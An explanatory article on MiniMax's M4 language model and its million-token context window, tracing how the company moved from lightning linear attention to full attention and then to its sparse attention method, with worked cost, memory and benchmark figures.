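# MiniMax M4: the one-million-token context window and native multimodality

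## What M4 is and what a one-million-token context costs

M4 is a large language model released on 3 December 2026 by MiniMax, a Hong Kong-listed Chinese AI company. It accepts text, images and video. MiniMax says it has 2.74 trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up a neural network, with 66 billion active for any one token. A token is the unit a model reads and writes, which can be a word, part of a word, or a piece of an image or video. M4 can take into account up to one million tokens at once, a limit called its context window. That is very roughly 750,000 words of English, though images and video count toward the same limit. MiniMax also calls M4 natively multimodal, a term for models trained on text, images and video together from the start, rather than text models with vision added later.

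Customers can use M4 through MiniMax's API (which lets other software send requests to the model), a subscription called M Plan, or the company's coding agent, MiniMax Code. Outside China, the API costs $0.80 per million input tokens and $3.10 per million output tokens, according to *MiniMax发布旗舰模型M4* (刘, 2026), an article in the business outlet Yicai. Input that MiniMax still has stored from an earlier request costs $0.05 per million tokens.

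Nobody outside the company can run M4 on their own machines yet. MiniMax's public repository contains a technical report and a notice that the weights (the model's parameters) will follow. It contains no weights or licence, according to 박 (2026), in *MiniMax M4 출시*, a Korean-language summary of the technical report. MiniMax intends to publish the weights once it and outside evaluators have finished their safety tests, and hopes to do so within weeks, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026). The plan still stood on 5 December, when IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026) noted that the testing firm Artificial Analysis lists M4 as a closed-weight model and that MiniMax was already developing a successor, M4.1.

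Outsiders can test M4's answers through the API, and some have. But 박 points out that they cannot reproduce MiniMax's figures on architecture and serving efficiency until MiniMax releases the weights.

### Attention, experts and the two phases of a request

A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers (68 in M4). In each layer, attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately.

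Attention starts with three learned matrices, which turn the vector of each token into a query, a key and a value. To update token i, the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token up to and including i. A high score means a good match. The layer divides the scores by √d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors, and applies softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The results are positive weights that add up to 1: scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output is the average of the values under those weights:

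output_i = Σ_{j ≤ i} softmax_j(q_i · k_j / √d) · v_j

A layer runs many copies of this calculation in parallel. Each copy, called a head, uses different matrices. Different heads can pick up different relations, such as the link between a pronoun and its noun.

The feed-forward part of M4 is a mixture of experts in every layer after the first four. Each mixture-of-experts layer has 384 routed experts, which are separate sub-networks, and one shared expert. A small learned router sends each text token through 4 of the 384, and every token also passes through the shared expert. As a result, M4 uses only 66 billion of its 2.74 trillion parameters, about 2.4%, for a given token. This reduces arithmetic but not storage, since the next token may need different experts and all 2.74 trillion parameters therefore have to be in memory. It also doesn't reduce the computation needed for attention over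 a long input.

Serving a request takes two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole input, many tokens in parallel. In decoding, it produces its output one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change during decoding, so the server computes them once and stores them in the KV cache. Without the cache, the model would process the entire conversation again for every token of its reply.

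### Computation grows with the square of the length

Full attention compares each token's query with its own key and the key of every earlier token. An input of n tokens contains n(n + 1)/2 such pairs, so doubling the input roughly quadruples the work. The number of pairs grows from about half a million at a thousand tokens to about 500 billion at a million, and the model has to compare every pair in every head of every layer.

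Attention takes more computation for each token as the number of earlier tokens grows. Users who send short inputs hardly notice, because most of the computation is then in the rest of the network, which does the same amount for every token. Rough arithmetic for a hypothetical full-attention model shows where that stops being true. The model has M4's 68 layers and 66 billion active parameters, with 64 query heads of dimension 128, the arrangement MiniMax used for its efficiency tests in *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), the paper on the attention mechanism of M4's predecessor, M3. Each active parameter takes about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, for a total of about 132 billion. Attending to one earlier token takes 512 operations per head, half for the score and half for adding the value to the average, or about 2.2 million over all heads and layers.

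Attention needs more operations than the rest of the network once the context passes about 59,000 tokens. For the millionth token, it needs 2.2 trillion operations, about 17 times as many as the rest. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* gave attention's quadratic growth as the reason MiniMax moved away from full attention with M3.

### Memory grows with every token

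The KV cache grows only in proportion to the length, which sounds harmless next to a square. In practice it is often the tighter limit. For each token the cache takes up

2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per value

where the 2 stands for one key and one value, and a KV head is a head that has its own keys and values. A hypothetical model with 68 layers, 4 KV heads of dimension 128 and one byte per value needs 2 × 68 × 4 × 128 × 1 = 69,632 bytes per token. At one million tokens that is about 70 GB, for one user. At two bytes per value, a common precision, it is 139 GB.

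This cache normally sits in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast and scarce memory attached to an AI chip. NVIDIA's B300 is in the class of chips with at least 256 GB of it, according to the model card of *MiniMax M3 MXFP4*, a version of M3 with most of its weights compressed to four bits each. A 256 GB chip could hold three of these 70 GB caches if it held nothing else, but it also has to hold the model. The compressed M3 takes 221 GiB (237 GB), which leaves 19 GB, enough for about 270,000 tokens of cache at the rate in the example. M4 is far larger, and at one byte per parameter its weights alone would fill eleven 256 GB chips.

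Large weights are easier for a provider to accommodate than large caches, because one copy of the weights serves every user at once. Each conversation needs its own cache, except for any opening text it shares with others. A provider with 700 GB of spare HBM could serve ten people at a million tokens each, or a thousand people at 10,000 tokens each.

Reading the cache also takes memory bandwidth. Under full attention, the chip must read all 70 GB to produce each new token, so generating 100 tokens per second for a single user requires reading 7 terabytes per second.

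MiniMax says that HBM capacity is a primary constraint on its research, and that the constraint tightened as contexts grew. It blames the limited supply of HBM in China in particular. Huawei's 950DT, one of the chips M4 runs on, has half the HBM capacity of NVIDIA's GB300, according to MiniMax. A chip with 128 GB or a little more could hold one of the example's caches, or at most two, before counting any model weights.

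The example falls between the extremes. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, released a model in September 2026 that keeps only 890 bytes per token in HBM, or under 1 GB at a million tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a Korean-language summary of the release. The same summary puts this at about 1/437 of what DeepSeek's 2023 model needed. At that ratio, the 2023 model would have needed about 389 GB for a million tokens, had it been able to take that many.

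### Ways to cut the cost

The formula for the cache shows where to look for savings. Fewer layers or smaller heads would weaken the model, and coarser values can only go so far, so designers have mostly gone after the number of KV heads. In the original form of attention every query head has its own keys and values. Grouped-query attention (GQA) lets several query heads share one KV head. Multi-query attention (MQA), which Noam Shazeer proposed in 2019, goes all the way and has every query head share a single one. With 64 query heads, and the other numbers as in the example, the difference is large:

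| Design | KV heads | Cache per token | Cache at one million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate keys and values for each query head | 64 | 1,114,112 bytes | 1,114 GB |
| GQA | 4 | 69,632 bytes | 70 GB |
| MQA | 1 | 17,408 bytes | 17 GB |

Sharing keys limits how much query heads can differ. Each head still has its own query, but heads that share keys compare their queries with the same key for each token. M4 uses MQA, with 128 query heads to one KV head. DeepSeek's V4 family also uses MQA, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how a single stored vector serves as both key and value.

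Sharing heads shrinks the cache but doesn't reduce the number of comparisons. Linear attention removes the comparisons by dropping softmax. With softmax, a layer has to keep every key, because the exponential of q · k does not separate into one factor for the query and one for the key. Without softmax, the layer can add up the products k_j v_jᵀ of all earlier tokens in one matrix and multiply each new query by that matrix. For heads of dimension 128, the matrix has 128 × 128 entries however long the text is. At one byte per entry, storing one such matrix for each of 64 heads in 68 layers takes 71 MB, as much as the example's KV cache needs for 1,024 tokens. The work per token also stays constant. But everything the layers retain about a million tokens has to fit into those 71 MB, and exact details from much earlier in the text are the most likely to be lost.

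MiniMax has its own version, lightning attention, which it combined with ordinary attention in its 2025 model M1. MiniMax reported that M1 needed a quarter of the computation that DeepSeek's R1 did to generate 100,000 tokens. Other developers still build such hybrids, and *FlashStates* (2026), software from Together AI and two American universities, is designed to serve them more efficiently.

Sparse attention keeps softmax and the individual keys and values, but each token attends to only some of the earlier tokens. The simplest rule is a sliding window, where each token attends only to the most recent few thousand. Newer designs learn which tokens to select. In the efficiency tests of *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, each query attended to 2,048 tokens regardless of input length, and the paper calculates that attention then takes 28.4 times less computation per token at one million tokens. This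 saving is far smaller than the roughly 488-fold reduction in tokens attended to, mostly because the layer still has to score the earlier context to choose from it.

Sparse attention reduces computation by reading only part of the key-value cache for each token, but the server must still store the whole cache because a passage that was irrelevant to the last thousand tokens may matter for the next one. M4 therefore pairs a new sparse attention method, MSA2, with a storage system, MFlashKV, that moves most of the cache from HBM to SSDs.

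### What a context window promises

A company that advertises a one-million-token window promises only that its model accepts inputs of that length. Such windows are not rare as of December 2026. MiniMax's own M1 accepted a million tokens in 2025, and DeepSeek's September model does too.

Running a model at that length at a tolerable price is harder, and this is the problem MSA2 and MFlashKV address. The price matters most for agents, programs in which a model works through a long task by itself and adds every file it opens and every result it gets to its context. MiniMax's *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a rapid shift from short exchanges to this kind of work. Suppose an agent sends nearly the same million tokens of history fifty times. At M4's prices, the input would cost $40 without caching, or about $3.25 if MiniMax still has the history in its cache after the first request.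 The rates are the same across the whole window, according to the software directory TrustList's *MiniMax M4*, even though a token late in a long input costs more to process than an early one. Prices are weak evidence about costs, since a company can sell below cost to win customers. But MiniMax has its own reason to make long contexts cheap, because it had to pay for them when it trained M4 by reinforcement learning with a one-million-token window, as its *Forge V2.0* (2026) reports.

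A model can accept a long input without using it well. MiniMax saw this while developing M2, when it compared full attention with a sliding-window version, which uses less compute, on RULER, a set of synthetic long-context tests. One task was to pick out the most common words from an input of 128,000 tokens. Raschka reports in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* that the full-attention model scored 90 and the sliding-window model 72, though both could accept the whole input. The gap does not carry over directly to M4, whose attention selects tokens by learned relevance and not just recency. But M4 also leaves out most of the context at each step, and its window is nearly eight times as long as the input in that test.

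## 2025: MiniMax tries linear attention, then returns to full attention

MiniMax first reached a one-million-token context window in January 2025, almost two years before M4, with its language model MiniMax-Text-01. Most of the model's layers used lightning attention, the company's version of linear attention. Nine months later, MiniMax dropped lightning attention for M2, which used full attention and had a context window less than a fifth as long.

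In *MiniMax-01* (2025), the technical report on the January model, MiniMax said context windows were typically 32,000 to 256,000 tokens at the time. It wanted a window about ten times as long. It also wanted to process a million tokens on a single machine with eight GPUs and 640 GB of memory, which ruled out using ordinary attention in every layer.

### Reordering the product

The method uses a piece of algebra that *Transformers are RNNs* (Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues, 2020) applied to attention. The queries, keys and values of n tokens form three matrices, Q, K and V, each with n rows and d columns. Without softmax, the attention output is (QKᵀ)V, where QKᵀ has n × n entries, one score for every pair of tokens. Matrix multiplication gives the same result wherever the brackets go, so the layer can instead compute Q(KᵀV), where KᵀV has only d × d entries. This reduces the work from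 the order of n²d to nd².

A language model also needs each token to ignore the tokens after it, so a single KᵀV for the whole text won't do. Token t needs the sum over tokens 1 to t only. The layer can keep that sum up to date as it reads:

S_t = S_{t−1} + k_t v_tᵀ, starting from S_0 = 0

o_t = S_tᵀ q_t

The state S_t is the d × d matrix that replaces the KV cache, and o_t is the output for token t. The output expands to Σ_{j ≤ t} (q_t · k_j) v_j, which is the weighted sum of ordinary attention with raw scores instead of softmax weights.

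Qin, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Lightning Attention-2*, add a decay factor λ to the recurrence:

S_t = λ S_{t−1} + k_t v_tᵀ

With λ below 1, a token's weight shrinks as more tokens follow it. At λ = 0.999, a token keeps 37% of its original weight after 1,000 further tokens and about 0.005% after 10,000. MiniMax gave different layers different decay rates, so that the early layers give more weight to nearby text.

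### Computing it in tiles

The recurrence needs little arithmetic, but it runs slowly on a GPU because each step must wait for the previous one to finish, and a GPU gets its speed from doing thousands of calculations at once. MiniMax thought this was probably why no leading open model had adopted linear attention nine years after researchers first proposed it.

Lightning attention gets around the problem by cutting the text into blocks, or tiles. MiniMax used blocks of 256 tokens. The GPU loads the queries, keys and values of one block from HBM into the small, faster memory on the chip, and then works through three steps:

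1. Within the block, it multiplies in the ordinary order. It computes the 256 × 256 scores, sets those for later tokens to zero, and multiplies the result by the values.
2. For all the text before the block, it multiplies the block's queries by the state.
3. It adds the two results to get the output, and adds the block's own keys and values to the state for the next block.

Each step multiplies whole matrices, which GPUs do efficiently. Only the handover between blocks has to happen in sequence, so a million tokens need about 3,900 sequential steps instead of a million. For blocks of B tokens, the total work is on the order of nd² + nBd, which is still proportional to the length of the text.

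MiniMax tested the training speed of 3-billion-parameter models on texts of 1,024 to 65,536 tokens. Lightning attention processed about the same number of tokens per second at every length. It was the only linear method tested that was faster than FlashAttention-2, a fast implementation of softmax attention.

### What a fixed-size state loses

A small example shows how linear attention loses detail. In a head with d = 2, the first two tokens have the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the query (1, 0) returns exactly v₁, the first token's value. If a third token has the key (0.6, 0.8), the same query returns v₁ + 0.6 v₃. The layer can't retrieve v₁ alone because the state holds only the sum.

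Tokens wouldn't interfere with each other if every token's key were at right angles to all the others, but d dimensions have room for only d such keys. With more than d keys, interference is inevitable, as *Triadic Linear Attention* (Sieberling, Runwal and colleagues, 2026) points out. The limit is 128 keys for each head in MiniMax-Text-01, and retrieval gets worse gradually beyond it.

Softmax attention also mixes values, but it can make the unwanted part negligible. If the query vector in the example were ten times as long, the scores of the three tokens would be 10, 0 and 6, and softmax (leaving out the division by √d) would give the first token 98% of the weight and the third 2%. In linear attention, a longer query vector scales all the scores equally, so the ratio of v₁ to v₃ stays at 1 to 0.6.

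*Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, 2026) measured the effect in four other linear designs, using models of about 340 million parameters. On most tokens, these models predicted about as well as a softmax model. The gap was widest when a rare token reappeared after the same preceding token, at least 512 tokens after its first appearance. In those cases, the softmax model gave the correct token an average of 1.7 to 2.3 times as much probability as the linear models did.

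They also found that the size of the state is only part of the explanation. A single linear layer trained only to look up pairs retrieved 3,018 to 3,442 of 4,096 pairs from a 16,000-token text, depending on the design. Ordinary training leaves much of this capacity unused, probably because looking up pairs helps predict few tokens. In their sample, only 1.7% of tokens completed a rare pair that had already occurred in the text.

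Capacity grew in proportion to the size of the state, at roughly one pair for every 36 numbers. At that rate, a lightning layer in MiniMax-Text-01, with about a million numbers in its state, would hold some 29,000 pairs, which is not much for a text of a million tokens. This estimate is a long extrapolation from small models without MiniMax's decay scheme.

### One softmax layer in eight

MiniMax found the same weakness before it built the full model. It trained models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, using softmax attention, lightning attention, or a mixture of the two. Pure lightning attention performed comparably on most benchmarks but did worse on needle-in-a-haystack tests, which require a model to find one planted sentence in a long text. MiniMax concluded that purely linear models are unsuitable as large language models.

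Putting softmax attention back in every eighth layer solved the problem, at least on these tests. The hybrid also beat pure softmax attention at retrieval. MiniMax attributed this to lightning attention's larger state, but that explanation is hard to accept because MiniMax counted only a softmax layer's running output as its memory and left out the KV cache, which stores the layer's information about earlier tokens.

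MiniMax-Text-01 has 456 billion parameters, 45.9 billion of them active per token. Of its 80 layers, 70 use lightning attention and 10 use softmax attention, in a repeating pattern of seven to one. Every layer has 64 heads of dimension 128, and in the softmax layers eight query heads share each KV head.

Only the ten softmax layers need a KV cache. At two bytes per value, the cache takes about 41 GB for a million tokens, compared with 328 GB for 80 softmax layers of the same kind. The states of the 70 lightning layers together add about 0.15 GB. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 456 GB of the machine's 640 GB. The remaining 184 GB is enough for the hybrid model's cache and states, but not for the cache of an all-softmax version.

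The ten softmax layers still compare every pair of tokens, so total computation still grows with the square of the length, though only about an eighth as steeply. At 1,024,000 tokens, MiniMax found that softmax attention took 95% of the combined time for attention and the feed-forward network, while lightning attention took less than 12%. If the feed-forward network takes equally long in every layer, one softmax layer, including its feed-forward network, takes at least 2.5 times as long as the seven lightning layers before it combined.

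### Trained on one million tokens, advertised for four

MiniMax trained the model on sequences of 8,192 tokens for most of pretraining, then raised the length to 128,000, 512,000 and one million. The last stage used 26 billion tokens of text. MiniMax advertised a window of four million tokens when the model is in use, four times the length of the longest training sequences. The evidence for that figure was a needle-in-a-haystack test, which MiniMax considered too easy to track the model's progress because the model reached its top score early in the long-context training.

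Its results up to one million tokens were stronger. On RULER, the set of synthetic tests that MiniMax later used for M2, the model's score fell by only about five points between 4,000 and one million tokens:

| Input length | MiniMax-Text-01 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 96.3 | 96.2 | 96.0 |
| 128,000 | 94.7 | 91.7 | 86.0 |
| 512,000 | 92.8 | 86.1 | 70.9 |
| 1 million | 91.0 | 85.0 | – |

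LongBench v2 is a set of questions about long documents, conversations and code. MiniMax-Text-01 got 56.5% right when it could reason before answering, compared with 51.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 53.7% for people. On the longest texts, from 128,000 to 2 million words, it dropped to 47.2%, while people again got 53.7%.

In a third test, MTOB, the model had to translate English into Kalamang, a language with very little text online, using a grammar book and example sentences in its context. Its score rose from 6.0 without the book to 51.6 with the whole book. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 57.9, but gained less because it started from 16.8.

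MiniMax published all these figures itself and released the weights, so outsiders could check them. It also built a vision model, MiniMax-VL-01, on top of the text model.

### M1 and the case for long outputs

In June 2025 MiniMax released M1, a version of the same model trained to reason at length before answering. M1 accepted a million tokens of input and could produce up to 80,000 tokens of output. Linear attention suits long reasoning because each reasoning token adds to the context the model must process when it generates later tokens.

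M1 is the model that needs three quarters less computation than DeepSeek's R1 to generate 100,000 tokens. At 64,000 tokens, MiniMax put M1's computation at less than half of R1's in *MiniMax-M1* (2025). Both figures are theoretical counts of operations, not measured times, and the two models differ in more than their attention. MiniMax completed M1's reinforcement learning in three weeks on 512 NVIDIA H800 chips, which cost about $535,000 to rent.

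M1 also did well on OpenAI's MRCR test, in which a model must find a particular item among several similar ones in a long text. The version of M1 with a 40,000-token output limit scored 76.1 at 128,000 tokens and 58.6 at one million. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored slightly higher at both lengths, with 76.8 and 58.8. Both models scored about 18 points lower at the longer length. OpenAI's o3 scored 56.5 at 128,000 tokens.

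When MiniMax lengthened M1's training texts too quickly, the gradients (the signals that adjust the parameters) exploded. MiniMax blamed the different decay rates of early and late layers, and extended the context more gradually, in four stages starting from 32,000 tokens.

MiniMax encountered a second problem during reinforcement learning. The software that generated M1's answers and the software that trained on them should have assigned the same probability to each token, but the probabilities differed enough to stop the model from improving. MiniMax traced most of the error to very large values in the output layer, and fixed it by computing that layer at higher precision. MiniMax had not seen the problem in smaller models that used softmax attention and had no mixture of experts, but those models differed from M1 in several ways, so this doesn't prove that lightning attention caused it.

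### Why M2 went back to full attention

M2 followed in October 2025, with softmax attention over all earlier tokens in each of its 62 layers. Many people asked MiniMax why it had returned to full attention. Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, answered in a post, and MiniMax (2025) published an edited version on 30 October. In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, Sun argues that the only practical reason to use efficient attention is to save computation, and that the saving is worthless if the model gets worse.

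MiniMax's small hybrid models had matched full attention, but in a larger one it noticed clear deficits in multi-hop reasoning, where a model has to find one fact, use it to find the next, and so on. Sun doesn't give a cause. One possibility is that small retrieval errors add up. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time gets a chain of five right only 77% of the time.

The benchmarks that MiniMax relied on during development had not revealed this. They included MMLU (general knowledge), BBH (a mix of reasoning tasks), MATH and LongBench. *MiniMax-01* compared two 28-billion-parameter models, and the hybrid scored higher than the softmax model on BBH (32.2 to 28.2) and about the same on MMLU (49.5 to 49.3).

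Once MiniMax knew about the weakness, it designed tests for it and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention again. But Sun could not tell whether success on those tests would carry over to larger models, or whether there were other hidden weaknesses. Finding out is difficult because harder tasks require far more computation to show a statistically significant difference between two models. Results can also change with the training data and the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the parameters.

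Then there was the software, which was much less mature for linear attention than for full attention. In theory, linear attention becomes cheaper at a few thousand tokens. Sun lists several obstacles to getting that saving in practice:

- **Memory traffic.** Many linear designs spend more time moving data than calculating, even in training, so much of the GPU's computing power goes unused.
- **Precision.** Linear attention is far more sensitive to rounding. This may be because the layer rewrites its state at every token, so errors can build up, while the keys and values in a KV cache stay as they were.
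- **Prefix caching.** Chat services save work by reusing what they computed for the earlier part of a conversation. A server can cut a KV cache at any token. A linear state is a running total, so the server can resume only from points where it saved a copy.
- **Speculative decoding.** To speed up output, a small module drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. If the model rejects some, a server can simply delete their entries from a KV cache, but it has to restore an earlier copy of a linear state.

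Sun thought all of these problems could be solved. MiniMax had already written software for MiniMax-Text-01 that combined lightning attention with prefix caching, so the complaint may have been mainly about the public tools that other people would use to run M2.

The evidence for these reasons is uneven. Anyone who knows the software can check the points about serving, but Sun's post gives no scores for the multi-hop deficits. The attention experiments in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* compare full attention with sliding-window hybrids, not with lightning attention. Those hybrids did badly on long texts, scoring 27.2 on English-to-Kalamang translation, for example, compared with 44.8 for the full-attention model.

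Sun's explanation is that the attention heads that look things up across a long text form early in pretraining, and that MiniMax introduced the sliding windows too late to change them. This is weak evidence about lightning attention. In MiniMax's earlier needle-in-a-haystack tests with 1-billion-parameter models, the lightning hybrid scored 95.7 and the best sliding-window hybrid scored 53.9.

The case against lightning attention on quality rests mostly on MiniMax's own account. That account deserves some weight, since the company was giving up a method it had promoted in two model releases. But it supports a narrower conclusion than many readers drew. In *Trouble in LA LA Land*, tscholak (2025), a researcher whose own team was building hybrid models, reported that people online had declared efficient attention dead within days, and objected that MiniMax had said no such thing. Sun's post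 says MiniMax was still working on efficient attention and that its benefits would emerge as texts grew longer and GPU progress slowed.

### The price of going back

MiniMax extended M2's training context from 8,000 tokens to 32,000 and then 192,000. It kept this design for the rest of the series. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks AI hardware, describes M2.7 as a continuation of M2 with the same 62 layers, full attention and 192,000-token window. NVIDIA (2026) lists M2.5 with lightning attention and a window of 204,800 tokens. The lightning attention entry is almost certainly a mistake, because MiniMax's report describes M2 to M2.7 as one series, with the changes made in training after pretraining.

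The return to full attention sharply increased the memory and computation needed for a million-token context. M2.7 needs 240 GB of memory per million tokens of context, on top of about 220 GB for its weights, according to *MiniMax M2.7*, vLLM's guide to running the model with its open-source serving software. That is nearly six times the 41 GB that MiniMax-Text-01 needs at two bytes per value, even though M2.7 has half as many parameters. Extending M2's window to a million tokens would have increased computation even faster than memory, because it would have multiplied the length by about five and the number of token pairs by about 26.

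MiniMax's linear-attention design could handle a million tokens but reasoned less reliably, while its full-attention design reasoned well but needed too much compute at that length. The company still needed a way to keep the individual keys and values, and softmax's ability to single out one of them, without comparing every pair of tokens. Its next attempt, in June 2026, was *MiniMax Sparse Attention*.

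## June to October 2026: M3 and the first MiniMax Sparse Attention

MiniMax released M3 on 1 June 2026, returning to a one-million-token context window. The model has about 428 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active per token, according to MiniMax's model card. MiniMax Sparse Attention (MSA) replaces full attention in most of its layers. *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, published the same month, explains how an MSA layer picks the tokens it attends to and how MiniMax trained it to do so.

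### Picking blocks, then attending to them

M3 has 64 query heads and 4 KV heads, so each group of 16 query heads shares one set of keys and values. MSA adds a small Index Branch. For every token, this branch computes one index key and four index queries, one for each group. The two learned matrices it uses for this are the only parameters MSA adds to a layer.

To process token i, the Index Branch compares a group's index query a_i with the index key b_j of every token j up to and including i:

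S_ij = a_i · b_j / √d_idx

Here d_idx is the length of the index vectors. The text is divided into blocks of 128 tokens, and each block B gets the highest score of any token in it:

M_iB = max_{j ∈ B, j ≤ i} S_ij

The group then selects 16 blocks. These always include the local block, which contains token i, and the other 15 are the remaining blocks with the highest M_iB.

The rest of the layer, the Main Branch, computes ordinary softmax attention over the tokens in those blocks. If I_i is the set of selected tokens up to and including i, the output of one query head is

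o_i = Σ_{j ∈ I_i} softmax_j(q_i · k_j / √d) · v_j

This is the full attention formula with a shorter sum. All 16 heads in a group attend to the same blocks, each with its own query.

Sixteen blocks hold 2,048 tokens, or slightly fewer while the local block is still filling up. M3's maximum context of 1,048,576 tokens contains 8,192 blocks, so each group attends to 0.2% of the text. The four groups select blocks separately, so together they can cover up to 61 different blocks, 15 each plus the shared local block. In the paper's plots of two layers, every group selects nearby text and the first block, but the groups select different distant regions.

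Scoring each block by its highest token score helps the selector find blocks that contain only one relevant token. If one token in a block scores 9 and the other 127 score 0, the block's average is about 0.07, so a selector that used averages would prefer a block in which every token scores 1. MoBA, an earlier design that also selects blocks, scores each block by the average of its keys. DeepSeek's DSA avoids the problem by selecting individual tokens, but all its query heads have to share one selection.

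Early versions of MSA had two more rules, which forced the layer to include the first block and a larger window of recent text. Many attention heads put a lot of weight on the first token of a text, probably because softmax weights must add up to 1 and a head that finds nothing relevant still has to put the weight somewhere. MiniMax dropped both rules when it found that the trained model selected those tokens anyway. Scores for reasoning, code and text prediction hardly changed.

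MSA also avoids some of the serving problems that had discouraged MiniMax from using linear attention. vLLM stores M3's keys and values in an ordinary paged cache, with 128-token pages to match the blocks, and keeps the index keys alongside. Prefix caching and speculative decoding therefore don't depend on saved copies of a linear-attention state.

### Teaching the Index Branch what to select

Training adjusts each parameter using a gradient, which measures how much the model's prediction error would change if that parameter changed slightly. A slight change in an index score usually leaves the same 16 blocks selected, so the layer's output stays the same and the gradient is zero. The ordinary language-modelling loss therefore cannot train the two index matrices.

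MiniMax therefore gave the Index Branch a target of its own, which is to predict where the Main Branch puts its attention. For each group, the training program averages the attention weights of the 16 query heads over the selected tokens. Call this distribution P. It also applies softmax to the index scores of the same tokens, which gives a second distribution, Q. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them:

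D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_j P_j · ln(P_j / Q_j)

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match. With two tokens, if the heads put 90% of their weight on the first and the Index Branch puts 50% there, the divergence is 0.37. If the Index Branch moves to 80%, it falls to 0.04. MiniMax averages the divergence over all tokens and groups in a layer, sums the averages across layers, multiplies the sum by a constant λ and adds the result to the language-modelling loss.

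The KL loss also caused problems in a pilot model with 10.5 billion parameters. The Index Branch takes its input from the rest of the network, so the KL loss changed the rest of the network too. When λ was large, occasional gradient spikes spread through the model, and its language-modelling loss diverged within a few hundred steps. At smaller values training stayed stable, but scores on short-text benchmarks slowly got worse. MiniMax thinks training lowered the KL loss by simplifying the main attention until the Index Branch could predict it, instead of by improving the Index Branch.

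The fix was to stop the gradient in two places. The training program treats both the input to the Index Branch and the target P as constants, so the KL loss can update only the two index matrices. With that change, the pilot trained stably at values of λ that had made it diverge, and the short-text scores no longer declined.

Sparse selection also posed a problem at the start of training. In the first few hundred steps, attention in the Main Branch quickly shifts from nearly even to much more concentrated. If sparse selection is on from the first step, the Index Branch has to learn to match this changing attention while its own choices are still close to random. The Main Branch then reads mostly irrelevant blocks, so it learns less and gives the Index Branch a worse target to learn from. MiniMax added a warmup in which the Main Branch uses full attention and the Index Branch learns from the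 Main Branch's attention weights over the whole text. Pilot runs with the warmup did better on both short texts and long-context retrieval.

MiniMax had also tried training the Index Branch more directly, by giving it values and adding its output to the layer's so that the language-modelling loss could reach it. Used alone, this method preserved the model's ability on short texts but left it poor at finding things in long ones, while the KL loss alone had the opposite effect. Combining the two worked best in the pilot. Once MiniMax introduced the warmup, however, the extra output made no consistent difference. On RULER, the model without it scored 83.0 at 8,000 tokens and 80.4 at 32,000, compared with 84.1 and 79.7 with it. MiniMax removed the extra output, which also means the Index Branch computes no exponentials when the model is in use.

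After the warmup, the KL loss covers only tokens in the selected blocks, so it doesn't directly penalize the Index Branch for missing a block that would have been useful to the main heads. MiniMax checked for such misses in a larger model by comparing the selected blocks with those that scored highest in the Main Branch. The Index Branch missed some, but the blocks it found carried most of the attention weight.

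Learned selection was also better than a fixed rule. MiniMax trained a sliding-window model that attended to the same number of tokens as MSA, but always chose the first block and the most recent tokens. Throughout training, it was worse than MSA at predicting the text of agent tasks.

### The cost at 1,048,576 tokens

The paper gives the number of operations that one attention layer needs for an input of N tokens:

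Full attention: 2 · H_q · d · N²

MSA: H_kv · d_idx · N² + 4 · H_q · d · N · 2,048

H_q and H_kv are the numbers of query heads and KV heads. The first MSA term is the Index Branch and the second is the Main Branch. The Index Branch takes little compute per pair of tokens because it has four heads instead of 64 and computes only scores, without averaging values.

With 64 query heads, 4 KV heads and a dimension of 128 for both kinds of vector, dividing by N gives the average per token:

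- Full attention: 2 × 64 × 128 × 1,048,576 = 17.18 billion operations
- Index Branch: 4 × 128 × 1,048,576 = 0.537 billion
- Main Branch: 4 × 64 × 128 × 2,048 = 0.067 billion

MSA needs 0.604 billion operations in total, 28.4 times fewer than full attention, which matches the figure in the paper. Selecting what to read accounts for 89% of those operations.

The balance is different for shorter inputs:

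| Input length | Full attention (billion) | Index Branch (billion) | Main Branch (billion) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 0.134 | 0.004 | 0.067 | 1.9 times |
| 32,768 | 0.537 | 0.017 | 0.067 | 6.4 times |
| 131,072 | 2.147 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 16 times |
| 1,048,576 | 17.180 | 0.537 | 0.067 | 28.4 times |

The Main Branch uses the same amount of compute per token at every context length, but the Index Branch still compares every pair of tokens. MSA's total compute therefore grows with the square of the length, as full attention's does, but with a coefficient 32 times smaller. With these head counts, the reduction in compute can approach a factor of 32 but never exceed it.

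MSA makes M3's cache larger, because the server also has to store the index keys, but it reduces how much the chip reads from memory. At one byte per value, each layer stores 128 bytes per token for the index key and 1,024 for the keys and values (vLLM, 2026). To produce a new token, the chip reads the index keys of the whole text but the keys and values of only 2,048 tokens. In total, it reads about an eighth of what full attention reads. Memory bandwidth usually limits decoding, so a layer can decode about eight times faster, not 28.

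### Measured speed

MiniMax timed MSA on NVIDIA's H800 against full attention with the same heads. At one million tokens, MSA was 14.2 times as fast in prefill and 7.6 times as fast in decoding. The decoding result is close to the limit set by memory traffic. In prefill, MSA achieved half the theoretical saving. MiniMax attributes the shortfall to building the index, selecting blocks, regrouping tokens and less regular memory access.

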